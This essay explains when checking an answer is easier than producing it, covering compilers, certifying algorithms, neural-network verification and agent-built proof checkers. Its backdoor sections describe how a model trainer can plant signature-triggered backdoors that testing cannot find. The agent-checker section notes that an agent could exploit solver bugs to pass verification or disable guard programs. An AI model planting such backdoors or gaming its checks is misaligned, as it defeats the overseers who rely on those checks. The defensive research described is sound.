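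Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that a fixed formal system (a set of axioms and rules of proof) that proves nothing false can prove this property for only finitely many strings. Suppose a program that searches through all the system's proofs takes 10,000 bits. Someone tosses a coin 12,000 times and wants a proof that no program under 11,980 bits prints the result. If the system had such a proof for any string, the search program could stop at the first one it found and print that string. Specifying the number 11,980 adds about 14 bits to the program. A program of about 10,014 bits would then print a string that supposedly needs at least 11,980, so no such proof exists. The same argument rules out proofs for all longer strings, so only finitely many strings can have one.

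Anyone who wants a long incompressible string therefore has to trust the process that produced it. A person who watches a fair coin land 12,000 times can be almost certain that the resulting string is incompressible, but someone sent the same string by email can't confirm this by studying it. A sudoku solution, by contrast, can be checked from the grid alone.

### Christiano's replies and the problem of adversaries

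Paul Christiano replied to Wentworth that most people's intuition that verification is easier than generation comes from everyday work rather than from NP. Investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and users can tell that a program is useful to them without being able to write it. He thought these cases were more relevant than NP to whether people can delegate work to AI.

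He also thought that Wentworth had shown only that making something can be easier than judging a borderline case. Anyone can make a pile of sand more than six inches tall by making it twelve inches tall. A customer who receives a pile of 6.0000001 inches would need very precise instruments and a definition of "tall" to check it, but could ask for a taller pile instead. Likewise, a customer who asks for a halting program might receive a program that searches the standard axioms of arithmetic for a contradiction and stops when it finds one. The customer can send it back without settling whether it halts.

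Other commenters wanted the producer to supply a proof. They pointed out that the checker in NP receives a certificate, while Wentworth's checker gets only the program. One commenter's example also supports their point, since it is very hard to confirm that a large number has exactly two prime factors unless the producer supplies the primes. Another commenter added that for a fixed yes-or-no problem, checking never has to be harder than generating, because the checker can run the generating procedure itself. This is Kompella and Adleman's trivial check, and it works only if the checker already trusts that procedure.

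Neither reply works for long random strings. Almost every such string is incompressible but has no proof that it is, so asking for another one leads to the same problem. However, few people need to delegate the task of producing random strings.

Wentworth answered that checking becomes hard when the claim covers *all* inputs, and harder when someone is trying to deceive the checker. A customer who rejects every doubtful program gives a dishonest supplier a reason to look for one that seems clear but isn't. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. If the penalty for missing one were death, almost nobody would feel competent to review. He also thought that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure.

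Christiano replied that under the same penalty for mistakes, nobody would be competent to write papers either. He said delegation requires a meaningful chance of catching a bad answer, not near-certainty. He agreed that verifying arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, and said this is because the defender has to search everywhere for a flaw that an attacker can hide in one place. But people can delegate the search too, because a reported flaw is usually easy to confirm, which is also the reason Leike gives for his reviewing assistant. Christiano had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and thought that laypeople could recognize the attacks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. He asked for an example of a real vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone reports it.

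Wentworth doubted that the lack of examples meant much, because people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common. He cited the unreliability of juries as a sign that ordinary people often can't tell when one lawyer has exposed a flaw in another's case. Christiano answered that researchers can study areas where the truth eventually becomes known. If nobody can follow Alice's explanation of a vulnerability, she can still prove it exists by breaking into the system.

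Christiano has a strong case about reported flaws, because a working attack is a certificate that anyone can check by running it. Wentworth's point concerns the claim that there are no flaws, for which a failed attack proves very little. One commenter described the resulting loop, in which the AI reports a problem, the programmer fixes it, and the AI looks again. The programmer never learns that the code does exactly what it should. How much this matters depends on how often delegated work needs that kind of assurance, and the same disagreement came up again in 2024 over delegating research.

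### What requiring a certificate costs

Programmers can often prove that their programs halt. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers repeatedly divides the larger by the smaller and replaces the larger with the remainder. The remainder is a whole number that shrinks in every round and can't go below zero, so the program must stop. A checker that requires such a proof will also reject programs that halt but whose programmers can't prove it. One commenter suggested a cruder test, which accepts only programs without loops or functions that call themselves. Every program it accepts will halt, but it rejects nearly all useful software.

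Better certificates reduce this loss but can't eliminate it. If a program without input halts, a log of its run proves it, though the log may be too long to read. But no sound checker has a certificate for every program that runs forever. If one did, people could decide whether any program halts by running it while trying every possible certificate. Eventually the program would stop or the checker would accept a certificate, but Turing proved that no procedure can decide every case. Similarly, no sound checker has a certificate for every program that halts on all inputs.

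People often accept this loss because a restricted set of answers is enough for their purposes. Most websites don't let commenters post raw HTML, the language of web pages, because it is hard to verify that a piece of HTML is harmless. They offer a simpler notation for things like bold type and links. The restriction shuts out a lot of harmless HTML, but commenters hardly miss it. The loss would be greater in a field where people tend to find the best answers before anyone can prove them right.

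### Certifying a trained network

Verifying one output of an AI system means checking a single answer, but trusting the system as a reasoner requires a claim about every input it might receive. Engineers have proved such claims for compilers and some other programs, but they designed those programs with a proof in mind, and nobody designs the individual weights of a neural network.

A simple network that computes its output in one pass always halts, so the obstacle to checking it is the number of cases rather than undecidability. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks built from ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. They asked whether any input within given limits can produce an output within given limits, for example whether a distant aircraft can trigger a sharp turn. This problem is in NP, because anyone can check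 a proposed input by running the network on it.

A reduction from 3-SAT shows that the problem is also NP-complete. It turns a 3-SAT formula into a network that takes each variable as 0 or 1. For each clause, the network computes 1 − max(0, 1 − *s*), where *s* is the number of true literals, which gives 0 if no literal is true and 1 otherwise. The network then adds up these results. For a formula with 200 clauses, an input that gives a total of 200 is a satisfying assignment. A certificate that *no* input gives 200 would prove the formula unsatisfiable, which makes checking the safety claim a coNP problem.

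The published proof has a gap. Network inputs can be fractions, so Katz and colleagues add units that are supposed to keep every input close to 0 or 1, but these units also allow 1/2. If every variable is 1/2, the three literals in each clause add up to 1.5, every clause counts as true, and even an unsatisfiable formula passes. The theorem still holds, because the gap is easy to close. Requiring *x* − max(0, 2*x* − 1) to equal 0 allows only 0 and 1. A reader who knows which input to try can confirm the gap in a minute, which fits Christiano's point about reported flaws.

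NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and the same team got useful results in practice. They examined 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, each with 300 ReLUs. The ReLUs allow 2^300 combinations of "on" and "off", but the solver had to try only a small share of them. One property limited the score a network could give to "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. The solver proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours in total and ran out of time on the other four. It also found a violation of another property, an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace.

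Later tools can handle larger networks. But these 2017 results rely on rounded arithmetic, which Katz and colleagues acknowledge doesn't guarantee soundness. Their properties were also simple inequalities on five inputs and five outputs, and nobody knows how to write "gives honest advice" in that form.

#### A claim that safety is impossible

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) claims to prove that safe, highly capable AI is impossible. The paper is a single-author preprint without peer review, and a Lean check of its core theorems was still in progress when it appeared. Three of its main arguments depend on assumptions that don't support the conclusion.

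The preprint shows that verifying safety is coNP-complete, a result similar to that of Katz and colleagues. But the proof covers only tolerated error rates below 2^−*m*, where *m* is the number of input bits. Yao applies it to a tolerance of one in a billion and claims that verifying safety to that level is infeasible for any sufficiently complex system. Since one in a billion is about 2^−30, the proof covers that tolerance only for systems with fewer than 30 input bits, and a computer can simply test every input to those. For a system of any size, about three billion random tests without a failure would support an error rate below one in a billion with 95% confidence. This works only if the inputs in real use resemble the tests, so it doesn't protect against someone who searches for the rare failure.

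According to another theorem, safe networks have zero volume in the space of all possible weights, so training would never find one. The proof assumes that a network's safety margin changes continuously with its weights. But then a network with a comfortably large margin stays safe under any small enough change to its weights, so the safe networks around it have nonzero volume. Yao's own experiment fits this better than it fits the theorem. Of 50,000 random policies, about 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the chosen limit of 1%.

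Yao also calculates that safe behavior is astronomically rare, assuming that exactly one function is safe. Even if that were true, the function's rarity wouldn't make it impossible to produce. For example, only one function correctly classifies every 1,000-bit number as prime or not prime, and programmers have implemented it many times.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Someone can also deliberately make a network hard to certify. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on applications the company hasn't seen. But the company may have built in a backdoor that it can use with a secret key. It can then get any application approved by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount requested.

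They show how to use digital signatures, the codes that let a recipient confirm who sent a message, to do this to any model. The company adds a component that looks for a valid signature hidden in the input and changes the model's answer when it finds one. Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered model differs from the original would be as hard as forging a signature. Testing is therefore unlikely to reveal the change, but a bank that can inspect the model's internals might notice the extra component.

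Another of their constructions withstands full inspection of the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses, which is the possibility that worried Leike. The proof assumes that a problem called *Continuous Learning With Errors* is hard, which follows if certain lattice problems used in cryptography are hard in the worst case. This construction covers a training method called random Fourier features. A similar one, which assumes that a problem called *sparse PCA* is hard, covers networks with a single hidden layer, but neither construction covers large language models.

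Where these results apply, an efficient certifier that sees only the finished network can't be both sound and useful. To be sound, it must reject the backdoored networks, and because it can't tell them from clean ones, it will reject nearly all the clean ones too. The bank could instead supply the random numbers for training itself and require a proof that the company used them in the agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training alone. The proof also doesn't solve the problem for a bank that relies on the company's expertise to choose the procedure.

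### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The bank may be able to remove the backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone seeing them. The method builds on program-checking research from the 1980s.

Suppose an untrusted program adds and subtracts numbers, keeps only the last two digits, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add 30 and 50, the user picks a random number, say 77, and asks for three results:

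1. 30 + 77, which gives 7.
2. 50 − 77, which gives 73.
3. 7 + 73, which gives 80.

The random number cancels out, so the result is right even if the program fails on "30 + 50" itself. All three steps are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). The user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common answer.

For a trained model, the defender queries random inputs that each look ordinary on their own, then combines the results into an answer for the input in question. An attacker who wants the model to seem accurate can't have corrupted its outputs on many ordinary inputs, so most of the results are uncorrupted. Adding a little noise to the input in question would be less safe, because the attacker could have corrupted the outputs for everything near it.

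The method requires no trust in the model, but it assumes that the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. That might hold for some scoring tasks, but there is no reason to expect it of open-ended questions. The defender is guaranteed answers that are accurate on average and essentially the same as they would have been without the backdoor, which is weaker than a guarantee that they are correct. Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They also describe a 2024 study by Christiano and three co-authors, in which the attacker chooses the function but the input is random. There too, defense is possible in some cases and impossible in others.

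### A limit on trusted reasoners

Even a network that somebody had certified would face a limit. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, define three properties:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. It may answer "don't know".
- It is *trusted* by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate, whatever their reasons.
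- It is *human-level* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to an instance, the system has at least some chance of solving that instance too.

They prove that no system can have all three. Their basic argument adapts Turing's and assumes that the system, *A*, always finishes. It uses a program, *G*, that runs *A* on *G*'s own text. *G* loops forever if *A* outputs "halts" and halts if *A* outputs anything else. An accurate *A* can't output "halts", because *G* would then loop forever. So *A* outputs something else, and *G* halts. Anyone who trusts *A* can follow this proof and conclude that *G* halts, but *A* can never give that answer. A longer version covers systems that use randomness or may run forever.

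The result also extends to finite problems. For any time limit *T*, there is a program with a short proof that it won't halt within *T* steps, yet an accurate system has to run for almost *T* steps before it can output that answer. A person who trusts the system could read the proof well before then.

None of this shows that people reason better than machines, and Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim it does. The person's proof depends on *A* being accurate, so the conclusion may be false if *A* makes mistakes. The same trick works on people. Anna can't correctly answer "Will Anna answer no to this question?", but a bystander who sees her stay silent can.

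The definitions also matter, because they allow the system only to answer or abstain. If it could reply "if I am accurate, *G* halts", it would tell the people who trust it what they need to know without making a false claim. Panigrahy and Sharan note that engineers could train a successor to *A* that solves *G* outright, but someone could then write a new version of *G* around the successor.

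## Compilers and algorithm libraries: verify the tool once or check every output

Software engineers have tried both approaches, and their work gives real figures for the effort of verifying a solver (*V*), building a checker (*K*) and running each check (*c*).

### Certifying algorithms in LEDA

LEDA is a library of algorithms, many of them for graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. One of its programs tests whether a graph can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. The program had a bug that went unnoticed through two years of heavy use. McConnell and colleagues recount that this convinced LEDA's founders, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, that library programs should supply certificates with their answers. Here, the certificate is a drawing without crossings if the answer is "yes", or a part of the graph that can't be drawn that way if the answer is "no", such as three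 houses each connected to the same three utilities. Mehlhorn claims in his lecture slides that he and Näher were the first to make certificates a design principle for a large library, in 1995.

A solver can often produce a certificate with little extra work. For example, a solver might be asked to split Ann, Ben, Cara, Dan and Eva into two teams with no enemies on the same team, when the five stand in a ring and neighbors are enemies.

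1. The program puts Ann on the red team.
2. It puts her enemies, Ben and Eva, on the green team and notes that Ann was the reason.
3. It puts Cara on the red team because of Ben, and Dan on the red team because of Eva.
4. It goes through all pairs of enemies and finds that Cara and Dan are both red.
5. It follows its notes back from each of them, Cara–Ben–Ann and Dan–Eva–Ann. With the pair Cara–Dan, these trails form a ring of five, which is the certificate for "no".

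The ring always has an odd number of people. Two people on the same team are both an even number of steps from Ann or both an odd number, so their trails add up to an even number, and the last pair adds one. If the trails meet before they reach Ann, the program cuts both at that point, and the number of people in the ring is still odd. If step 4 finds no conflict, the two teams are the certificate for "yes".

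Checking saves little computing time here because the solver is already fast. The user benefits because the checker is much simpler than the solver. This simplicity matters more for the drawing problem, where the fast algorithms are notoriously hard to program correctly. The checker also makes testing easier, because testers can try the program on any input instead of only those with known answers.

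McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, which cover the usual problems of an introductory course. They also prove that any deterministic program can be made to supply some kind of certificate without becoming much slower. But their construction is artificial and requires a formal proof that the program is correct, so it doesn't help with programs that nobody has verified.

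### From a large gap to none

Multiplying matrices is a case where checking saves a lot of computing time. The schoolbook method for two 1,000×1,000 matrices *A* and *B* computes a million entries with 1,000 multiplications each, or 10^9 in total. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper way to check a claimed product *C*:

1. Pick a column *r* of 1,000 random digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
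2. Multiply *B* by *r*, which takes 10^6 multiplications and gives another column of 1,000 numbers.
3. Multiply *A* by that column, which takes another 10^6.
4. Multiply *C* by *r*, for a total of 3 × 10^6.
5. Accept if the columns from steps 3 and 4 are identical, and reject otherwise.

The two columns always match if *C* is right, and differ with probability at least 1/2 if it is wrong. To see why, suppose *C* has an error in row 4, column 7, and imagine picking the seventh digit of *r* last. Changing that digit from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results in row 4 by the size of the error. The difference can't be zero for both choices, so at least one of them exposes the error.

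After *k* rounds with fresh random digits, a wrong product passes with probability at most 2^−*k*. Twenty rounds take 6 × 10^7 multiplications, about a seventeenth of the work of redoing the product, and reduce the chance of accepting a wrong one to less than one in a million. The solver doesn't have to supply a certificate, but it must not have access to the random digits in advance. If the seventh digit were 0, a solver with access to it could put anything in column 7 undetected. The check also assumes exact arithmetic. With rounded numbers, the checker has to tolerate small differences, so it can miss small errors.

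How much faster checking is than solving depends on the solver as well as the checker. If OpenAI's claimed exponent of 2.25 for matrix multiplication is correct, checking a product would be faster than computing it with the best possible method by a factor that grows only as *n*^0.25, which is less than 6 for *n* = 1,000 if we ignore constants.

Sorting has a smaller gap between solving and checking. A standard method needs about 20 million comparisons to sort a million numbers, and the checker needs 999,999 to confirm that they are in order. The checker must also confirm that the output contains the same numbers as the input. This is easy if the solver states where each number stood in the input, because the checker can then look up each position, confirm that the number matches, and mark the position as used.

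*Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives adding two 900-digit numbers as an example of a task where checking the answer takes about as much work as finding it. A checker can't do much less work, because any digit it skips could be wrong.

There may also be no faster way to check a long simulation, such as a weather forecast, than to run it again. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so a single early mistake can make every later result wrong. If the solver saves every intermediate state, the checker can test a random 1% of the steps, but it will miss a single faulty step 99% of the time. Some interactive proofs let a checker verify a computation without rerunning it, but the machine that ran the computation must do extra work.

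### Three approaches to compiled code

A compiler translates a program from a language such as C into instructions for a processor. Its mistakes are hard to notice because the programmer's own code is correct. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) report in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* that the version of the GCC compiler shipped with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 mistranslated a short function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255. The resulting code returned "true".

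A correct compiler must preserve what the program does. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* defines this precisely for source programs that never do anything undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. The compiled program must also never do anything undefined, and all its observable behavior must be behavior that the source program allows. Observable behavior here means whether the program finishes and what it exchanges with the outside world. It excludes running time, so a correct compiler could still produce code that reveals a password through its timing.

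Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman introduced *translation validation* in 1998. The compiler remains unverified, but after each run a separate program called a validator tries to show that the compiled code behaves like the source. No procedure can decide this for every pair of programs, so a sound validator has to reject some correct translations. The validator could also contain a bug. But if someone proves it sound, the compiler and validator together give as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler, because they either produce correct code or report an error.

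In *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s, the compiler produces a program together with a proof that the program has some property, such as never accessing another program's memory. The recipient checks the proof with a small proof checker, so they don't need to trust the compiler or the sender. The proof covers only the stated property, so the program can still compute wrong results.

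The remaining approach is to prove the compiler correct, so that users don't have to check its output. But the proof doesn't show that the compiler is useful. Leroy points out that a compiler would also count as verified if it rejected every program with an error message, since it would never produce incorrect code.

### CompCert

Leroy's compiler, CompCert, is the best-known result of this approach. It compiles a large subset of C. Leroy wrote and verified most of the compiler in the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq. CompCert works in 14 passes, each with its own proof that it preserves the program's behavior, and together these proofs cover the whole chain.

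When Leroy first described the project in full, it had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. About 14% of those lines define the compiler's algorithms, 10% define the languages involved, and 76% are proof, so each line of the compiler needed more than five lines of proof. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) gives later figures of 50,000 lines and four person-years. In exchange for the guarantee, users get somewhat slower programs. In Leroy's first tests, the compiled code was on average 12% slower than code from GCC at its second optimization level. On 64-bit ARM processors, according to the CompCert manual, it runs at about 90% of the speed of code from GCC 11 at the first level.

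CompCert doesn't rely on proof alone. A program can use any number of variables, but a processor has only a few dozen registers, the fast storage slots in which it calculates. Two variables can share a register only if the program never needs both at once. The compiler builds a graph in which each variable is a point and a line joins any two that can't share. It then has to color the points so that no line joins two of the same color. Each color stands for a register or a slower slot in memory. Finding a coloring with the fewest colors is NP-hard.

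Leroy used an existing coloring method that was difficult to prove correct, so he left it unverified. After each run, a small checker, proved correct in Coq, confirms that the two ends of every line have different colors. This is much the same check as for the two teams, with more than two colors. The checker also confirms that each variable has the right kind of storage for its type. If either check fails, compilation stops. Leroy still had to prove that the graph contains every line it needs, because a valid coloring of an incomplete graph could make two variables overwrite each other. The checker doesn't test how good the coloring is, but a poor coloring only makes the program slower.

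In *Validating register allocation and spilling* (2010), Rideau and Leroy went further and built a validator for the results of the entire pass, which they proved sound in Coq. According to a post from Inria, the French research institute where Leroy worked, this lets developers try different allocation algorithms without writing new proofs.

#### What random testing found

Yang and colleagues spent three years looking for compiler bugs with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. They compiled each one with several compilers, ran the compiled programs and compared their outputs. If one compiler's program gave a different output from the majority, that compiler probably had a bug. For this to work, each program must have only one correct output, so Csmith has to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behavior in the C standard and make sure that none of 52 kinds of unspecified behavior affects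 the result.

They reported more than 325 new bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the other major open-source compiler. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently translated others incorrectly. Turning off optimization is a common precaution in safety-critical work, but 23 of the GCC and LLVM bugs appeared even with it off.

Yang and colleagues also found bugs in CompCert. Six were silent translation errors in its front end, which Leroy had not yet verified. One of these made the compiled program evaluate −1 ≤ 1 as false. Two other bugs produced instructions with a number too large for the space available. The assembler caught them, but the proof had not ruled them out because CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted the size limit. Yang and colleagues found no wrong translations in the verified middle of the compiler after about six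 years of processor time, although they had found many of the other compilers' bugs in that part. Leroy responded by extending the proof to more of the front end.

These bugs were in parts that Leroy had already listed as trusted:

- the formal definitions of C and of the processor's instructions
- the unverified parser, assembler and linker
- the software that turns the Coq code into a running program
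- Coq itself

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) includes some of the techniques CompCert uses to call external algorithms among the possible sources of error. So checking an unverified component's result isn't quite enough, because the code connecting the component to the proof can also go wrong.

Ordinary compilers have improved since. John Regehr, who helped build Csmith, later wrote on his blog about two runs of a million random programs each, which found no errors in CompCert and only one in GCC. GCC's developers soon fixed it. If a million programs produce no errors, the error rate for programs like Csmith's is below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. But in 2011 Csmith did not generate programs with strings, recursion or floating-point numbers, while CompCert's proof covers every program that its verified part accepts.

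### When proving the tool pays off

CompCert takes at most about twice as long as GCC to compile a program, so its users lose little time per run by choosing a proven compiler. A separate check of each translation would sometimes reject correct code, leaving the engineer without a program to install. Proving the tool correct is worthwhile when many people will use it, somebody can specify what it should do, and it is small and stable enough that the proof can be kept up to date.

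GCC and LLVM meet only the first condition. They have millions of lines of code and change constantly. Yang and colleagues think verification tools can't catch many of these compilers' bugs, because nobody wrote down precisely what the faulty parts should do. For software like this, checking the output is more realistic. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with its own correctness proof, took this approach. They tried CompCert, but it produced slower code and its proof used a different logic from theirs. They kept GCC and built tools to prove that the compiled kernel still does what its C code specifies.

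McConnell and colleagues argue that only certifying algorithms are satisfactory for complex algorithmic tasks. CompCert is a counterexample if compiling counts as such a task, although its register allocation, whose output is checked on every run, supports their view. For each compiler pass, Leroy either proved the pass correct or checked its output, depending on which took less work.

### Checkers built by AI agents

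*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, November 2026) applies output checking to the verification tools themselves. It starts with Verus, which verifies Rust programs. Verus turns a program and its specification into formulas that describe how the program could fail. It then passes them to z3, a solver for SMT, an extension of SAT that includes arithmetic and other theories. Verus accepts the program if z3 answers "unsatisfiable" for every formula. That answer alone includes no proof to check, and z3 has had dozens of bugs that made it give wrong answers. An AI agent rewarded for passing verification could learn to exploit such bugs.

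Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, had AI agents build checkers for such answers. Nearly all the agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5. He decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, and the agents wrote all the code and proofs, which no human reviewed. For most kinds of certificate they produced two checkers:

1. Agents write a specification in the proof assistant Isabelle, along with a checker and a proof that it is sound.
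2. After review, the environment blocks the agents that do the remaining work from changing the specification.
3. Other agents write a faster checker in Rust and verify it with Verus, against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification.
4. A separate agent reruns all the tests from a clean state, because an agent's report on its own work doesn't count as evidence.
5. A list called a trust manifest records everything that users must still trust.

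#### A certificate with hints

For SAT, the checkers use an existing certificate format called LRAT. For example, suppose a formula has four clauses: (1) "*x* or *y*", (2) "*x* or not *y*", (3) "not *x* or *y*" and (4) "not *x* or not *y*". No assignment satisfies all four, and the certificate shows this in two steps.

- Step 5 adds the clause "*x*", with the hint "1, 2". If *x* were false, clause 1 would force *y* to be true, and clause 2 would then be false.
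- Step 6 adds the empty clause, a contradiction, with the hint "5, 3, 4". Clause 5 makes *x* true, clause 3 then makes *y* true, and clause 4 is false.

The hints list the clauses the checker must use, in order, so it never has to search. This keeps the checker simple enough to verify. For z3, the agents modified the solver to write similar certificates, with extra step types for arithmetic and the other theories.

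Verus relied on z3 to verify the Rust checkers, which creates a circularity problem. Philipp therefore had the new checkers certify every answer that z3 had given during that verification. An Isabelle checker, whose proof doesn't depend on Verus or z3, also had to accept each answer.

#### Results and cost

The checkers certified all 3,726 formulas that Verus produced for 20 Rust packages. The packages were the three new checkers and 17 small examples, on which the agents had developed the format, so the result doesn't show how well the format would work on other people's code. For clingo, a logic-puzzle solver that researchers also use to look for attacks on security protocols, both checkers accepted 15,662 proofs. Another 31 runs produced no valid proof, and 322 used options that the format doesn't support.

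Checking all 20 packages took 1,345 seconds, compared with 1,405 seconds for Verus itself, but a single package accounted for 1,291 of Verus's seconds. For the other 19, checking took about five times as long as the original verification (602 seconds against 114). Philipp measured these times on a busy laptop, so they are rough, but they suggest that *c* can exceed the effort of finding the answer. The reason to check anyway is to avoid trusting z3.

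The checkers also exposed errors in other tools. On 18 November Philipp reported that z3 and clingo's core solver, clasp, returned "unsatisfiable" for problems that had solutions. Three existing proof checkers accepted proofs of false claims. One of them, drat-trim, misread 010 as 8 because some programming languages treat numbers with a leading zero as base 8.

Another error would have passed even a sound proof checker. A new solver, Sundance, ignored instructions to withdraw an assumption. Given "assume *x* = 1, withdraw that, assume *x* = 2", it reported that the assumptions contradict each other and supplied a valid proof that *x* can't be both 1 and 2. Philipp's verified SAT checker accepted this proof, which was correct but for a different problem. A checker can prevent this only by reading the original problem directly, as his SMT checkers do.

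#### What remains trusted

Users of these checkers no longer have to trust z3, clasp or the AI agents' reports. They still have to trust Isabelle, several compilers, the programs that read the input files, the code that prints the verdict, and the part of Verus that translates Rust before it produces any formulas. Philipp knows of three bugs there, each of which lets Verus accept a proof of something false. These bugs don't undermine his guarantee for z3's answers, because an Isabelle checker must also accept every result. They could still affect someone else's program, because z3 would give a correct answer to the wrong formula.

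Nobody read the code for the input readers either, although it is part of the trusted base. Philipp relied instead on second implementations and on tests with deliberately inserted errors. When he tested the whole system in this way, the verified checkers rejected every false certificate. The ordinary programs that guard the process, such as the one that protects specifications from changes, let several kinds of errors through until he had the programs fixed. They still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed.

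Separate agents reviewed the specifications for one component six times and found serious faults in four of those reviews. The component had passed all its own checks in every round. Independent review helped, but nearly all the reviewers ran on the same model as the agents that wrote the work, so they may miss the same faults.

Philipp's design reduces how much a person must read. The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust, while the specifications and their copies come to about 5,000. Those 5,000 lines need careful reading, because a checker can meet its specification and still be flawed. For example, the SAT specification requires only soundness, so a checker could satisfy it while rejecting every proof or secretly copying its input somewhere else.

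## The Riemann Hypothesis proof of November 2026: 17 million lines checked by machine

The Riemann Hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …. This sum converges only for some complex numbers *s*, but mathematicians extend the function to all others except *s* = 1. The hypothesis states that every zero of the function has real part 1/2, apart from the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. This would mean that the primes stay about as close to their average distribution as possible.

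On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He published a four-page note and a library of Lean code, which has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he published no mathematical paper because he thought a written version would be unreadable, since the machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. At ten minutes a page and 2,000 hours a year, reading the draft would take about 21 years.

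The work took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November, according to the note's timeline as summarized by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting that mirrors the whole numbers. Stepanov used functions that are zero many times over at the same point. This involves something like differentiation, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge instead used a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude worked out that the chain should have √*X* steps for a sum over the primes and their powers up to *X*.

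Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. He admitted in a footnote that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense". Since nobody could rely on his understanding of the proof, the case for believing it rested on the Lean code.

### How a proof kernel works

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In theory people could do this by hand, but there are far too many steps, so in Lean the proof kernel does the checking.

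Lean treats a statement as a *type* and a proof of that statement as a *term* of that type. Programmers use types to record what kind of thing a value is. For example, 7 has the type "whole number". A proof of "*P* and *Q*" is a term of the type *P* ∧ *Q*, made up of a proof of *P* and a proof of *Q*. A proof of "if *P* then *Q*" is a term of the type *P* → *Q*, which is a function that turns any proof of *P* into a proof of *Q*. To check a proof, the kernel works out the type of the term and compares it with the statement.

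Here is a complete theorem in three lines:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) :
    P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line gives the theorem a name and lets *P* and *Q* be any two statements. The second is the claim that "*P* and *Q*" implies "*Q* and *P*", and the third is the proof. The kernel checks it as follows:

1. The term is a function whose input, `h`, is a proof of *P* ∧ *Q*.
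2. `h.right` is the second half of that pair, so it has type *Q*. `h.left` has type *P*.
3. `And.intro` pairs two proofs, so the output has type *Q* ∧ *P*.
4. The whole function has type *P* ∧ *Q* → *Q* ∧ *P*. This matches the claim, so the kernel accepts.

If the author had written `And.intro h.left h.right`, the output would have had type *P* ∧ *Q*, and the kernel would have rejected the proof.

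A proof of a claim about every number is also a function that takes a number and returns a proof of the claim for that number. The kernel sometimes has to calculate, for example to confirm that 2 + 2 and 4 are the same, so a short proof can take a long time to check.

Users rarely write such terms themselves. They write shorter commands, which a large part of Lean called the elaborator turns into terms, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* explains. *Lean*, MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. The term is a certificate, and the kernel checks it the same way whether a person, a search program or Claude produced it.

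The kernel checks a long proof one declaration at a time. Once it has accepted a lemma, later proofs can refer to that lemma by name. Alpöge's proof, together with everything it uses from existing libraries, contains 1,468,418 declarations, and the kernel can check them without processing the argument as a whole. The same kernel works for any theorem because the statement is part of its input, whereas each of Blum's checkers was specific to one problem. Someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

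### The statement

Alpöge didn't have to write the statement, because Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics in Lean, already had one. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll described work on it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof existed. In words, the definition is:

*For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and there is no natural number n with s = −2(n + 1), and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.*

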